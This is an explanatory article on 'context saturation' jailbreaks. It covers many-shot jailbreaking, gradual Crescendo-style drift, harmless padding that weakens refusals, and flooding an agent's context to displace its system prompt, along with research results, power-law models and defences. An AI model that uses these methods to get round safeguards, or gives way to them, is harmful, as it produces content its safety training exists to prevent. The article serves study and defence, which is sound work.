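# Context saturation as a jailbreak technique and how frontier developers have documented it

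## What is context saturation?

Context saturation occurs when a language model's context window fills to the point where the model's safeguards become less reliable. A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It produces text by predicting each small piece from the text before it, and its context window is the most text it can take into account at once. Someone may fill the window on purpose as a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards exist to prevent. The window may also fill up during a long conversation or task. The companies that build the leading models have published on both cases, mostly under other names.

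### Tokens, turns and the window

Models process text in units called tokens, and developers measure the size of a context window in tokens. A token can be a single character, a short word or part of a longer one. According to Google's guide for programmers, *Understand and count tokens*, one token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. Models also process images, sound and video as tokens.

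A chat model keeps no memory of a conversation between messages. Each time the user writes something, the application sends the model the entire conversation so far, with the new message at the end. Each message is a turn, and every turn makes the next input longer. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the documentation for the Claude models, compares the context window to a "working memory" and lists what takes up room in it: messages, attached documents, the results of tools such as web search, and the answer the model is still writing.

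The system prompt also takes up room. It contains instructions that a developer or operator places before the conversation, which users usually can't see. In the simulated programming session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the system prompt loads first and occupies 4,200 of the window's 200,000 tokens.

Suppose a recipe assistant has a context window of 2,000 tokens, far smaller than any current model's, and a system prompt of 300. A user asks for a quick dinner and mentions a nut allergy in a 50-token message, and the model answers in 250. The conversation is now 600 tokens long, and when the user asks about dessert, the model receives all 600 again plus the new question. If every exchange takes 300 tokens, the system prompt and five exchanges total 1,800. The sixth question brings the total to 1,850, which leaves 150 tokens for an answer that needs 250.

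What happens next depends on the software around the model. Anthropic's programming interface returns an error if the input alone is too big for the window. If the input fits but the answer runs over, newer Claude models stop partway through. A chat application may instead discard the oldest messages first, so the model no longer sees the allergy and could well suggest a satay in its sixth answer. *Context Length*, a London School of Economics page, gives an example counted in words. If a 500-word prompt starts a chat in a 2,000-word window and the chat grows to 2,100 words, the model can no longer see the first 100 words of the prompt. Losing them may make no difference or may ruin everything after it, depending on what they said. The remaining option is compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a summary, so the allergy survives only if the summary mentions it.

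### How large windows have become

According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a typical context window held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, the length of a long essay. By April 2024, it reports, some models could take a million or more, the length of several long novels. That is a 250-fold increase in about fifteen months. *What is a long context window?* (Gartenberg, 2024) described the window of Google's Gemini 1.5 in February 2024 as the longest of any large foundation model to date.

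The maximum window size has hardly changed since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000 tokens for that model, and Google lists 1,048,576 for Gemini 4. Meta advertised ten million for Llama 4 Scout, but Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* found that the companies hosting the model at launch offered between 128,000 and 328,000. The main change is that more models now have a large window. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a million tokens for all four of the company's latest models, including Haiku 5.5, its low-priced model for sorting and routing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, took 200,000.

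A million tokens is 600,000 to 800,000 English words by Google's ratio, far more than a person could type in an afternoon. Video can fill a window much faster. A one-hour video lecture comes to about 1.08 million tokens in one of Google's processing modes, which is more than Gemini 4 can hold. The window in a consumer app may also be much smaller than the model's own. AI Toolbox, a software vendor, lists 32,000 tokens for Gemini app users without a paid plan. That is about 20,000 to 25,000 words, counting both sides of the conversation, which a talkative user could reach in a few long sittings.

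### What the safeguards are

A safeguard is anything meant to prevent harmful output, and a commercial chatbot has safeguards in different places. One is safety training, in which the developer adjusts the model before release so that it declines certain requests, which is called a refusal, or answers them in a safer form. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it has trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm and to steer the person towards help. Safety training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so it takes up no room in the context window.

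Classifiers are separate from the model and screen its inputs or outputs. OpenAI uses them to block responses that go against the model's safety training. The same underlying model can be offered with or without them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same capabilities, but Fable 5 has classifiers that can decline a request, while Mythos 5, which is available only to selected customers, does not.

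How a long context could defeat a safeguard depends on where the safeguard sits. A system prompt is text in the context window, so an application can cut it, a summary can garble it, and a large amount of other text can compete with it. Safety training is not in the window, so a long context can at most outweigh it, not push it out. People have used "context saturation" for attacks on both kinds of safeguard, which causes much of the confusion about the term.

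### Where the phrase comes from

"Context saturation" is a security practitioners' term. Max Andreacchi, a consultant who specialises in simulating attacks, used it in *This One Weird Trick* (2025), a post on the blog of his firm, SpecterOps, about jailbreaks that take more than one prompt. He wrote that context saturation can be "very effective in jailbreaking the model" and that frontier researchers and developers have documented it. He mentioned it in only one sentence and did not define the term, describe an example, or name the documents.

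Two publications fit, but Anthropic's 2024 post is the more likely one. Near the start of his own post, Andreacchi mentions many-shot jailbreaking, Anthropic's name for its finding. He also says researchers have considered shrinking context windows but that this would be worse for users, and Anthropic had made the same point. However, OpenAI had published its statement about safeguards in long conversations only ten days before Andreacchi's post, which also discusses OpenAI's work.

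Anthropic and OpenAI were describing different things. Anthropic's attack arrives in a single prompt, however many exchanges it imitates. OpenAI was writing about real conversations that had gone on for a long time. Andreacchi treats "multi-turn", "many shot" and "many prompt" as names for one kind of attack, so it is unclear from his wording which he meant.

Other practitioners use the term in yet another sense. *Context-Window Saturation*, a glossary entry from the security vendor Zealynx, defines it as an attack in which a large volume of relevant-looking hostile text displaces the system prompt from an AI agent's context window. (An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks in steps.) The definition doesn't mention long runs of examples or long conversations.

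### Four things it can cover

The most deliberate version is many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a prompt with invented exchanges where an assistant goes along with harmful requests, then adds a real request at the end. With enough examples, the model tends to continue the pattern. Anthropic reported this in its own models and in other companies'. The technique relies on in-context learning, in which a model adapts to patterns in its context without any change to its weights. The same ability lets a model format an invoice correctly after seeing a few samples. Many-shot jailbreaking needs an attacker because people do not accidentally paste in hundreds of scripted examples of an assistant misbehaving.

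A context window can also be filled with harmless text, which raises the question of whether the volume of text alone makes a model less likely to refuse a harmful request. An attacker could add this text on purpose, but anyone who uploads a long contract or a folder of source code creates the same condition unintentionally. Developers have so far described a related failure. Anthropic warns of "context rot", a decline in accuracy and recall as the number of tokens grows, but this concerns the quality of the model's work and may not apply to its refusals. *LongGuard* (2026) found a similar problem in classifiers, which miss more unsafe text when long harmless text dilutes it.

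Drift, or gradual change over many turns, can be hostile or innocent. The hostile form is well known as Crescendo, the name Russinovich and Salem (2025) of Microsoft gave to a jailbreak that begins with harmless questions and uses the model's own answers to move it gradually towards something it would have refused at the outset. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) has since tracked this kind of pressure over much longer conversations, to a depth of 101. The innocent form happens without anyone planning it. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions", giving the example of a person in distress.

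The remaining case is the loss of instructions from a full context, as happened with the nut allergy. Ordinary use can cause this. An application may drop the text, or a summary may leave it out. The text may also stay in the window but no longer have much effect on what the model does, which is harder to notice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that, with no attacker involved, the company's models were "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts" (a rollout is one complete run of a model through a task).

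Zealynx defines context saturation as an attack in which a flood of text pushes the system prompt out of the context, or reduces its "effective weight" while it remains in place. The first effect is doubtful for at least some systems. An interface like Anthropic's rejects an oversized input instead of quietly deleting the system prompt, so an attacker cannot push the instructions out just by sending too much text. That would require an application that discards its oldest text without exempting its own instructions. The second, milder effect could occur on any platform, though experiments would be needed to establish whether it does.

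Real cases will often involve more than one of these. A ChatGPT conversation of several hundred messages is long, has had many turns in which to drift, and may have lost its opening from the context window. Any of these could cause a bad answer at the end. OpenAI's explanation that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the exchange grows suggests either drift or the effect of length alone. To tell the causes apart, researchers have to vary one and hold the others constant, for example by putting the same request after a long harmless text and then after an equally long run of compliant examples.

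## How can a long run of examples override safety training?

Many-shot jailbreaking is the easiest form of context saturation to study because researchers can increase the number of invented exchanges, or "shots", placed before the real request. Researchers had already tried the technique with a handful of examples in 2023. Anthropic's April 2024 study used hundreds, far more than most context windows of early 2023 could hold.

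### The 2024 experiments

Most experiments used Claude 2.0. The harmful requests concerned violence and hatred, deception, discrimination, and regulated goods and services such as drugs and gambling. The researchers used a classifier to check whether each answer was a refusal. The attack never worked with 5 examples in the prompt but worked consistently with 256. The success rate was still rising at the longest prompts they tried, at nearly 70,000 tokens.

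On the deception requests, a prompt with 205 examples succeeded in 61% of attempts. Changing the prompt before it reached the model cut that to 2%. On two milder tests, the model adopted the bad behaviour almost completely. In one, the examples showed an assistant insulting people who had asked harmless questions. The other used yes-or-no questions written to detect traits such as psychopathy.

The comparison between companies uses only the yes-or-no questions. Anthropic tested Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and about 128 examples were enough to make all of them give the undesirable answers, so the weakness was not limited to one company's training. But agreeing with a callous statement does much less harm than explaining how to build a weapon, and the results for serious requests come mainly from Claude 2.0.

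The standard attack also needed access to a model's programming interface, because ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert an invented conversation history.

A separate group within the team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Many-shot jailbreaking succeeded more often than any other technique on that benchmark. The paper calls this an unofficial replication, which seems right because different people ran it, but on the same model and for the same paper.

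### The power law

A success rate is a blunt measure. If a model refuses a thousand times out of a thousand, the rate is zero, and it stays at zero even if ten more examples have brought the model much closer to complying. The researchers therefore also measured the probability that the model gave to a particular harmful answer, whether or not it ever produced that answer. They could do this because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The results followed a formula:

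average of −log P = C·n^(−α) + K

Here P is the probability of the harmful answer, n is the number of examples before the request, and the logarithm is natural. The negative logarithm is zero when the model is certain to give the harmful answer and grows as that answer becomes less likely, so a falling curve means that safety training is becoming less effective at preventing it. The average is over many harmful requests.

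C sets the height of the curve when there are very few examples, so it measures how firmly the model resists at the start. The exponent α sets how fast further examples reduce that resistance. If K is above zero, it is a floor that the average cannot fall below, however many examples are added.

A power law is a formula in which one quantity varies with a fixed power of another. This one is a straight line when K is zero and both axes of the graph are logarithmic. C sets where the line starts (its intercept), and α sets how steeply it falls (its slope).

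In an invented model with K = 0, C = 8 and α = 0.5, the negative log-probability with one example is 8, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−8), or 0.03%. With 16 examples, it falls by a factor of four (the square root of 16) to 2, which corresponds to a probability of 13.5%. With 256 examples, it falls by a factor of 16 to 0.5, and the probability is 61%. The table adds two variants of this model.

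| Examples (n) | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C doubled to 16 | α halved to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 13.5% |
| 4,096 | 88% | 78% | 37% |

The two changes work equally well at 16 examples, but beyond that the smaller exponent gives more protection. Doubling C only quadruples the number of examples an attacker needs, so the model with the doubled C reaches 61% at 1,024 examples. The model with the smaller exponent is still at 13.5% after 256 examples and does not reach 61% until 65,536.

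These percentages are geometric means of the probability of one exact answer, not the share of attempts that succeed. The two are close for a yes-or-no question but far apart for a long written answer. In one of the deception tests, the negative log-probabilities were above 500 because the measure sums the negative log-probability of every token in one specific text. A probability of e^(−500) is effectively zero, yet a model can still give a harmful answer in other words. The law is therefore good for tracking how quickly a safeguard weakens, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the safeguard will fail.

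Anthropic compared five sizes of model from the Claude 2.0 family and found that the larger ones had a larger exponent α on many tasks. In the invented model, raising α from 0.5 to 0.75 would cut the number of examples needed to reach 61% from 256 to about 40.

### Why safety training delayed the attack

Developers mostly use two kinds of safety training. In supervised training, the model learns to imitate good answers that someone has written or selected. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the training rewards the better ones. Anthropic tracked the curve during both. C rose and α did not fall, which is the case in the second column of the table. The trained model was much less likely to misbehave when it saw few or no examples, but each added example weakened its resistance at the same rate as before.

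The researchers then trained a model to respond harmlessly to the attack itself, using prompts with up to ten examples, and tested it on prompts with up to 30. Again, only C changed. Reinforcement learning gave the same result, with no noticeable change in K, even when attack prompts made up half the training mix. After enough supervised training, examples of good behaviour no longer improved the model's answers, because it had already learned to answer that way without them, but harmful examples still worked on it.

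Raising C delays the attack, which is useful when the context window is small because an attacker may run out of room before reaching the number of examples required. According to the paper, this might be enough for models with small windows. But context windows grow, and in the invented model a developer would have to double C four times just to cancel their 250-fold growth up to April 2024. Other jailbreaks can also bring C back down.

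Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) later got a better result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They found the same power law in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, then trained the model on about 4,000 conversations, a mix of ordinary chat and attacks that ended in a proper response. This flattened the slope on all four test sets and eliminated the downward slope on three. In the insult test with 48 examples, the original model gave an acceptable answer 3% or 4% of the time, depending on which of two other models judged it. The retrained model did so at least 97% of the time.

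This result contradicts the earlier finding that training does not change the slope, though it is not a fully independent check because Panickssery also co-wrote the 2024 study. The two researchers attribute the difference to their training data, which included attacks with altered labels for the two speakers.

The studies also differ in the length of the attacks they tested, which may matter more. Anthropic tested its retrained model on longer attacks than the model had trained on. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks of up to 49 examples of one kind and 65 of another, and tested on no more than 48. Two of their test sets contained requests from outside the training data, so the effect of the training did carry over to new content. With only 8,192 tokens, they could not test whether it also carries over to new lengths, which is what matters for a million-token window. On the test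 set where some slope remained, they projected that the retrained model would begin to fail at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, so retraining would again have delayed the attack rather than prevented it.

### In-context learning as the explanation

Anthropic regards many-shot jailbreaking as a special case of in-context learning in which the model picks up a harmful pattern. The attack still worked in some tests where the examples covered different topics from the final request, so the model can't have been copying the answer from its prompt.

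The explanation would also account for the effect of size, since larger models tend to be better at in-context learning, at least on some tasks.

The main evidence is that the jailbreak and ordinary learning from examples follow similar curves. When the researchers gave a model growing numbers of examples from six harmless question sets, covering subjects including trivia, logic and common sense, the negative log-probability of the right answer also fell along a power law. They then analyzed a simplified mathematical model of induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and repeat what came after it, and found two ways these could produce a power law.

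The similar curves for the jailbreak and ordinary in-context learning could have different causes, because power laws are common in machine learning. Researchers have also found them in how performance improves with model size and the amount of training data. Showing that the jailbreak and in-context learning share a mechanism would require finding the parts of a model responsible for one and checking that disabling them also stops the other. The 2024 study did not attempt this or test the induction-head idea in real models, so its description of the matching curves as "some evidence" is about right.

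If a model learns from harmful and useful examples through the same mechanism, training it to ignore the harmful ones may also make it worse at learning from the useful ones. Ackerman and Panickssery tested for this with a puzzle about odd and even sequences, which a model can solve only by working out the rule from examples. Their retrained model did as well as the original. This is encouraging, but they tested only one puzzle on one small model, and they had included some number-sequence tasks in the training to protect the ability.

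### Examples as evidence

In-context learning is poorly understood, so calling the jailbreak a case of it does not fully explain why it works. One popular account treats each example as evidence about which kind of text the model is continuing. During its original training, a model learns to continue many kinds of text, including conversations with a careful assistant and conversations with a reckless one. At the start of a chat, the careful kind is far more probable. Each harmful exchange in the prompt makes the reckless kind more probable, until the model responds as a reckless assistant would.

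Suppose the starting odds are a million to one against the reckless assistant, and each example is twice as likely to occur in a conversation with that assistant as in one with a careful assistant. Each example then doubles the odds in favor of the reckless assistant, and after 20 examples the odds are about even. If safety training had raised the starting odds from a million to one to a billion to one, the attacker would need only ten more examples.

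Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this idea into a formula and compared the raw version of Llama 3.1 8B with Meta's assistant-trained version. The assistant training lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back. As in the earlier 2024 result, training changed where the model started but left it able to pick up the pattern. Among tiny models trained on artificial data, the larger ones needed more retraining before their starting probabilities shifted, which suggests another reason why size might make the problem worse.

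The formula fit the data about as well as its rivals. Its average error across seven assistant models from Google and Meta was 0.163, compared with 0.168 for the power law and 0.160 for an S-shaped curve with no theory behind it. Arora and colleagues therefore say that their results are compatible with the evidence account but do not prove it.

A stronger kind of test is to reach into the model and change something. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, did this with activation steering, which adds a fixed quantity to a model's internal activity to make a trait stronger or weaker. They proposed that steering changes the starting odds while examples supply evidence, and that the two simply add up. Without steering, their formula is:

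log odds of the harmful trait = b + γ·n^β

Here b is the logarithm of the starting odds, which is negative for a well-behaved model, and γ is the weight of the evidence. β is below 1, so each example counts for less than the one before. The trait becomes more likely than not when the total passes zero. If β is 0.5, doubling b quadruples the number of examples needed, as doubling C did in the earlier example.

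The formula predicts that as examples are added, the probability of bad behaviour will barely move at first, then rise steeply, then level off. That would explain how an attack can fail completely with 5 examples and work reliably with 256. Bigelow and colleagues found this S-shape in Llama-3.1-8B with up to 128 examples, using some of the same personality questions as the 2024 study. Steering moved the curve left or right as they had predicted. Their estimates of the tipping points had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual ones.

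This is better evidence than a curve that fits the data, because the theory predicted the effect of an intervention. But it comes from small models answering mostly yes-or-no questions, and the formula describes average behaviour better than individual responses. In some models, such as Microsoft's phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) extends the evidence account to models that accept images as well as text. It predicts how jailbreak success varies with the number of harmful examples and with the ratio of harmful to harmless ones, and reports that several models behaved as predicted. If the ratio matters, harmless examples should count as evidence against harmful behaviour, and the paper proposes a defence that adds them to the prompt.

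### Examples as temporary training

A second account compares the examples to training data. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, and each example changes the model's weights slightly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* that harmful examples in a prompt affect the model's internal activity in much the same way, except that the weights don't change and the effect ends with the prompt.

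They placed one harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful examples and recorded the model's internal activity at the end of the request. In two small models, the activity after one example resembled the usual activity for harmful requests. It shifted gradually as the number of examples rose, and after 16 it resembled the activity for a harmless request. The evidence account explains this result equally well, because if a model's estimate of what kind of conversation it is in changes, that change must appear somewhere in its internal activity.

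The mathematical argument for the training account is less convincing. The derivation starts by assuming that reading the examples acts like a training step, then works out which direction that step would push the model. It also averages the examples' effects instead of adding them, so it does not explain why 256 examples should have a stronger effect than 16.

Chen and colleagues also derived a defence from their account: adding one fixed example of a refusal after the user's request. This cut the success rate of many-shot prompts on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 63.5% to 4.2%. Placing the same example at the start of the prompt left the rate at 58%. Their equation adds the effects of the safe and harmful examples together and has no term for position, so the sum alone cannot explain this difference.

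### Number or length?

In the 2024 tests, prompts with more examples were also longer, so either the number of examples or the length could have overridden the safety training. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* by filling prompts of the same length with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples, at lengths of up to 128,000 tokens. In the Llama and Qwen models they tested, the attack's success depended much more on prompt length than on the number of examples. Success peaked at between 512 and 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the limit of the context window. Harmless filler often worked as well as harmful examples, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model is learning a harmful pattern.

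This is the most direct challenge to the in-context learning explanation, but the set-up weakens it. The main tests opened with a malicious instruction, which was itself a jailbreak attempt. When the researchers used a safe instruction instead, the early peak largely disappeared and the models resisted until the context window was nearly full, so the malicious instruction may have caused the peak. The researchers also counted successful attacks and did not measure log-probabilities, so their uneven curve does not rule out an underlying power law.

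However, length cannot explain one of Anthropic's results, in which prompts with equal numbers of examples succeeded or failed depending on the topics the examples covered. Kim and colleagues also found that harmful examples worked better than harmless ones on the raw version of Llama-3.1-8B, as the in-context learning account predicts, but worse on the version with assistant training. Both effects could be real, and their relative strength could depend on how a developer trained the model.

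### Newer models

The five models that the 2024 study compared are long out of date. The most recent many-shot results come from Chen and colleagues, who published in May 2026 but tested models from 2024 and 2025. Their attack succeeded about 10% of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 256 examples, it succeeded 10.7% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% against DeepSeek-V3, and both rates had risen as the prompts grew longer. All four rates are far below the 63.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

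The exact counts should be treated with caution, because the paper gives the same 39.5% success rate for a Qwen model at 32 examples in one place and at 256 in another. Models with low figures can also still be vulnerable to other attacks. GPT-4o failed every time on one set of requests under Crescendo, a gradual attack. The low figures may reflect training specifically against many-shot prompts after Anthropic warned other developers about the technique ahead of publication, or screening outside the model may have caught some of the attempts. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

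Many newer models also work through a problem in writing before they answer, unlike the models in the 2024 study. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that two early OpenAI models of this kind, o1-preview and o1-mini, resisted a variety of attacks better when given more computation for reasoning. In many cases the attacks' success rate fell towards zero, though there were important exceptions.

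*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested models from 2026 for "universal" jailbreaks of any kind, defined as those that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model could pass this test and still have a many-shot curve that slopes downwards, since an attack that works half the time would not count. No public study appears to have measured that curve on the leading models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether their developers have reduced α or only raised C.

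## Does length alone weaken refusals?

A many-shot prompt fills the context window and also shows the model a pattern of compliance. To test length alone, researchers replace the harmful examples with text that doesn't demonstrate compliance, such as pages from a novel, encyclopedia articles or random tokens. In results so far, some models refuse less as the harmless text grows, some refuse more and a few hardly change.

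Kim and colleagues got similar results on Llama 3.1 with meaningless placeholder text and with their other harmless filler. Besides the malicious instruction in most of their prompts, their choice of requests is a problem. They kept only 50 requests, all of which the models had refused in a short prompt. The refusal rate therefore started at 100% and could only go down. If a model had refused some of those requests by chance, almost any change to the prompt could have led it to comply.

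### Padding an agent's instructions

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) offers a cleaner test by adding harmless text to AI agents' instructions. The researchers asked the agents to use simulated tools to carry out harmful jobs from the AgentHarm benchmark, such as fraud and disinformation, along with harmless jobs for comparison. They chose the easiest version of each job, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to use first, so that any failure would more likely come from the added text than from the difficulty of the job.

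The padding was mostly between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens long. It consisted of random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia and textbook passages related to the type of harm, or descriptions of other jobs that the prompt told the agent to ignore. The researchers placed it before or after the description of the real job. The table gives their results for random tokens placed after that description.

| Model | Advertised window (tokens) | Refusals of harmful jobs | Performance on harmless jobs |
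|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% to 40% or less at 200,000 tokens | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the limit of the window | Fell by 10 percentage points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest padding tried |

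The paper gives two figures for Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate at 200,000 tokens, both far below the original 80%. The rate is about 10% in the abstract and half the original, or 40%, in the results.

GPT-4.1-nano refused more and Grok 4 Fast refused less, but both models were also losing the ability to complete their tasks, so these changes do not necessarily mean that one became safer and the other more dangerous. Grok's performance collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, a small fraction of its advertised window, and by 200,000 it could not complete even the harmless tasks. An agent in that state may refuse less without doing more damage. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals. A model that can no longer make out its task might reply that it cannot help, which looks much like a refusal. When they extended the padding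 to 800,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusals fell again while its performance kept getting worse.

The timing of a refusal also matters, because an agent that refuses late may already have gathered information or contacted another service. Most refusals came straight after the job description, but a small share came only after the agent had used at least one tool. Longer padding raised that share, especially in Grok 4 Fast.

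Both models got worse at harmful tasks sooner when the padding came after the task description than when it came before. GPT-4.1-nano did best when the padding was fiction and worst when it was descriptions of other tasks, which the model could confuse with its own. These comparisons measure how much of a task the agent completed, so they are better evidence about ability than about willingness to refuse.

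### When the model has to infer the request

To learn whether length weakens refusals specifically, researchers need a test in which the model can still do the task. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) came closest to such a test in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* They gave 15 models several versions of 100 harmful requests from the public AdvBench dataset. One version included the complete request somewhere in the text, while the others required the model to infer it from scattered information. They ran every version both with no added text and within passages from old books that brought the context to 16,000 or 64,000 tokens.

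The "safety ratio" is the share of answers that did not completely fulfil the harmful request, as judged by another model. It is broader than a refusal rate because a vague or confused answer also counts as safe. The table shows the average ratio for all 15 models and the individual ratios for five of them. The figures for inferred requests are averages over three versions of differing complexity.

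| Model | Stated request, safe answers at 0 / 16,000 / 64,000 tokens | Inferred request, safe answers at 0 / 16,000 / 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 models | 100% / 96% / 95% | 56% / 43% / 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% / 100% | 85% / 71% / 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% / 100% / 100% | 81% / 60% / 52% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 100% / 99% / 98% | 91% / 58% / 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% / 72% / 55% | 27% / 5% / 6% |
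| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100% / 100% / 100% | 44% / 64% / 60% |

When the request was stated outright, length made little difference to most models. Gemini 3 Flash accounted for more than half of the total decline at 64,000 tokens, and the other 14 models averaged 97%. These scores may be slightly too high, because a model that overlooks a request in a long book also gives a "safe" answer. When Fu and colleagues ran a similar test with harmless requests, GPT-oss-20b, a smaller version of GPT-oss-120b, answered 95% correctly with no added text and 75% at 64,000 tokens.

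Inferred requests were a much bigger problem, though mostly not because of length. The models gave unsafe answers to them 44% of the time even with no added text. Adding text made the models less safe on average, and nearly all of that decline came in the first 16,000 tokens. Twelve of the 15 models were less safe at 64,000 tokens than with no added text, and three were safer, one of them by less than a percentage point. In a larger run with three models and all 520 AdvBench requests, the decline continued for longer, with safe answers to inferred requests falling from 81% to 57% and then to 47%.

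Fu and colleagues tested whether the models failed because they could not piece the request together, or because they did so and then did not refuse. They gave three models matching tests with harmless objectives. The models worked out the objective 95% to 100% of the time at every length. On the most complex version at 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-20b understood every harmless objective but gave a safe answer to only 40% of the harmful ones.

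This is the best evidence so far that harmless text can weaken a safeguard while leaving the model's abilities intact. GPT-oss-120b's understanding stayed nearly perfect as the context grew, while its safe answers fell by more than half. The comparison is indirect, because a model that understands a harmless objective may process a harmful one differently. The accuracy figures are also all multiples of 5%, which suggests each comes from only a few tests.

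### More reasoning

If models understand a request but fail to recognise it as harmful, more reasoning before they answer might help. The GPT-oss models have low, medium and high reasoning settings. For inferred requests in a 64,000-token context, GPT-oss-120b gave safe answers 12% of the time on low, 40% on medium and 63% on high. With no added text, the figures were 72%, 91% and 92%. More reasoning therefore offset only part of the effect of length. Going from medium to high also more than doubled the amount of reasoning, which adds cost and delay.

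GPT-oss-20b's written reasoning suggests why this helps. At 16,000 tokens on the low setting, in 73% of its answers the model had put the objective together without recognising the harm. On the high setting, this fell to 13%. The share of answers in which it complied but added a warning also fell, from 20% to 10%. Better recognition of harm is therefore a plausible reason for the improvement, although Fu and colleagues point out that reading the reasoning cannot prove it.

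The gains match Zaremba and colleagues' earlier finding that extra computation helped models resist other kinds of attack. However, both results come from OpenAI models, and other companies' reasoning settings may work differently.

### What the added text is about

In benchmarks built from realistic documents, subject matter can have a larger effect than length. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,543 tasks, such as summarising or rewriting a document, in which the instruction invites a harmful answer. The documents average 5,424 words and deal with sensitive subjects such as money laundering or self-harm. Of 16 2024-generation models, only two versions of Claude 3.5 gave safe answers more than 55% of the time.

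All 16 models did better with the instruction alone. GPT-4o, for example, was safe 74% of the time without a document and 40% with one. This comparison exaggerates the effect because the test with a document was scored more strictly. Lu and colleagues ran it twice, with the instruction before the document and then after it, and counted the model as safe only if both answers were safe. The test without a document required only one safe answer. If GPT-4o had an independent 74% chance of answering safely each time, it would pass both trials only 54% of the time. The scoring rule could therefore account for more than half of GPT-4o's decline.

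Two smaller experiments by Lu and colleagues better separate length from content. In the first, they kept the length the same and paired instructions with random words, unrelated documents, or the original documents. All four models tested were least safe with the original documents, and random words had about the same effect as unrelated documents. In the second, they varied the length. Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the document grew, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words and then hardly changed.

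For the GPT-4o models, having a related document mattered a lot, but its length mattered little. The content of a document about money laundering may also have an effect, by supplying facts for a harmful answer or making the request look like ordinary research. The Llama result is better evidence that length matters because the researchers put the most relevant paragraphs in the shortest version, so the longer versions mainly added less relevant text.

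Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, likewise found that long, harmless text on a related subject made several small models refuse less often, depending on where the request appeared. The effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash was weak.

### Is attention spread too thin?

A common explanation for all this is attention dilution. To produce its next token, a language model weighs the tokens already in its context, using many components called attention heads. In the standard design, each head calculates a score s for every token and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

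weight of token i = e^(s_i) / (sum of e^(s_j) over all tokens j)

Every added token makes the sum larger. Unless the scores change, everything that was already in the context gets a smaller share.

Suppose a safety instruction is 100 tokens long and e^s is 10 for each of them, while e^s is 1 for each token of filler. With 1,000 tokens of filler, the instruction gets half of the attention. With 100,000 tokens, it gets about 1%. But because the formula is exponential, a head could restore the instruction's half by raising s for each instruction token from 2.3 to 6.9. Dilution can therefore happen in any model of this design, but it is not inevitable.

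The usual explanation is that early instructions lose influence as the context grows. That could explain why a system prompt loses its effect, but not why a model without any safety instruction refuses less, because safety training is not part of the context. In such a model, the harmful request itself would have to lose influence, becoming too weak a signal to trigger a refusal. The two explanations lead to different predictions and are supported by different evidence.

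In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested whether instructions fade over long contexts. They gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, a safety instruction, then up to 65,536 tokens from a 1908 book about horses, then a jailbreak prompt. As predicted, the instruction protected the model less as the text between it and the jailbreak prompt grew longer, but eventually the model did worse with the instruction than without it. Fading alone should only have reduced the instruction's benefit to zero.

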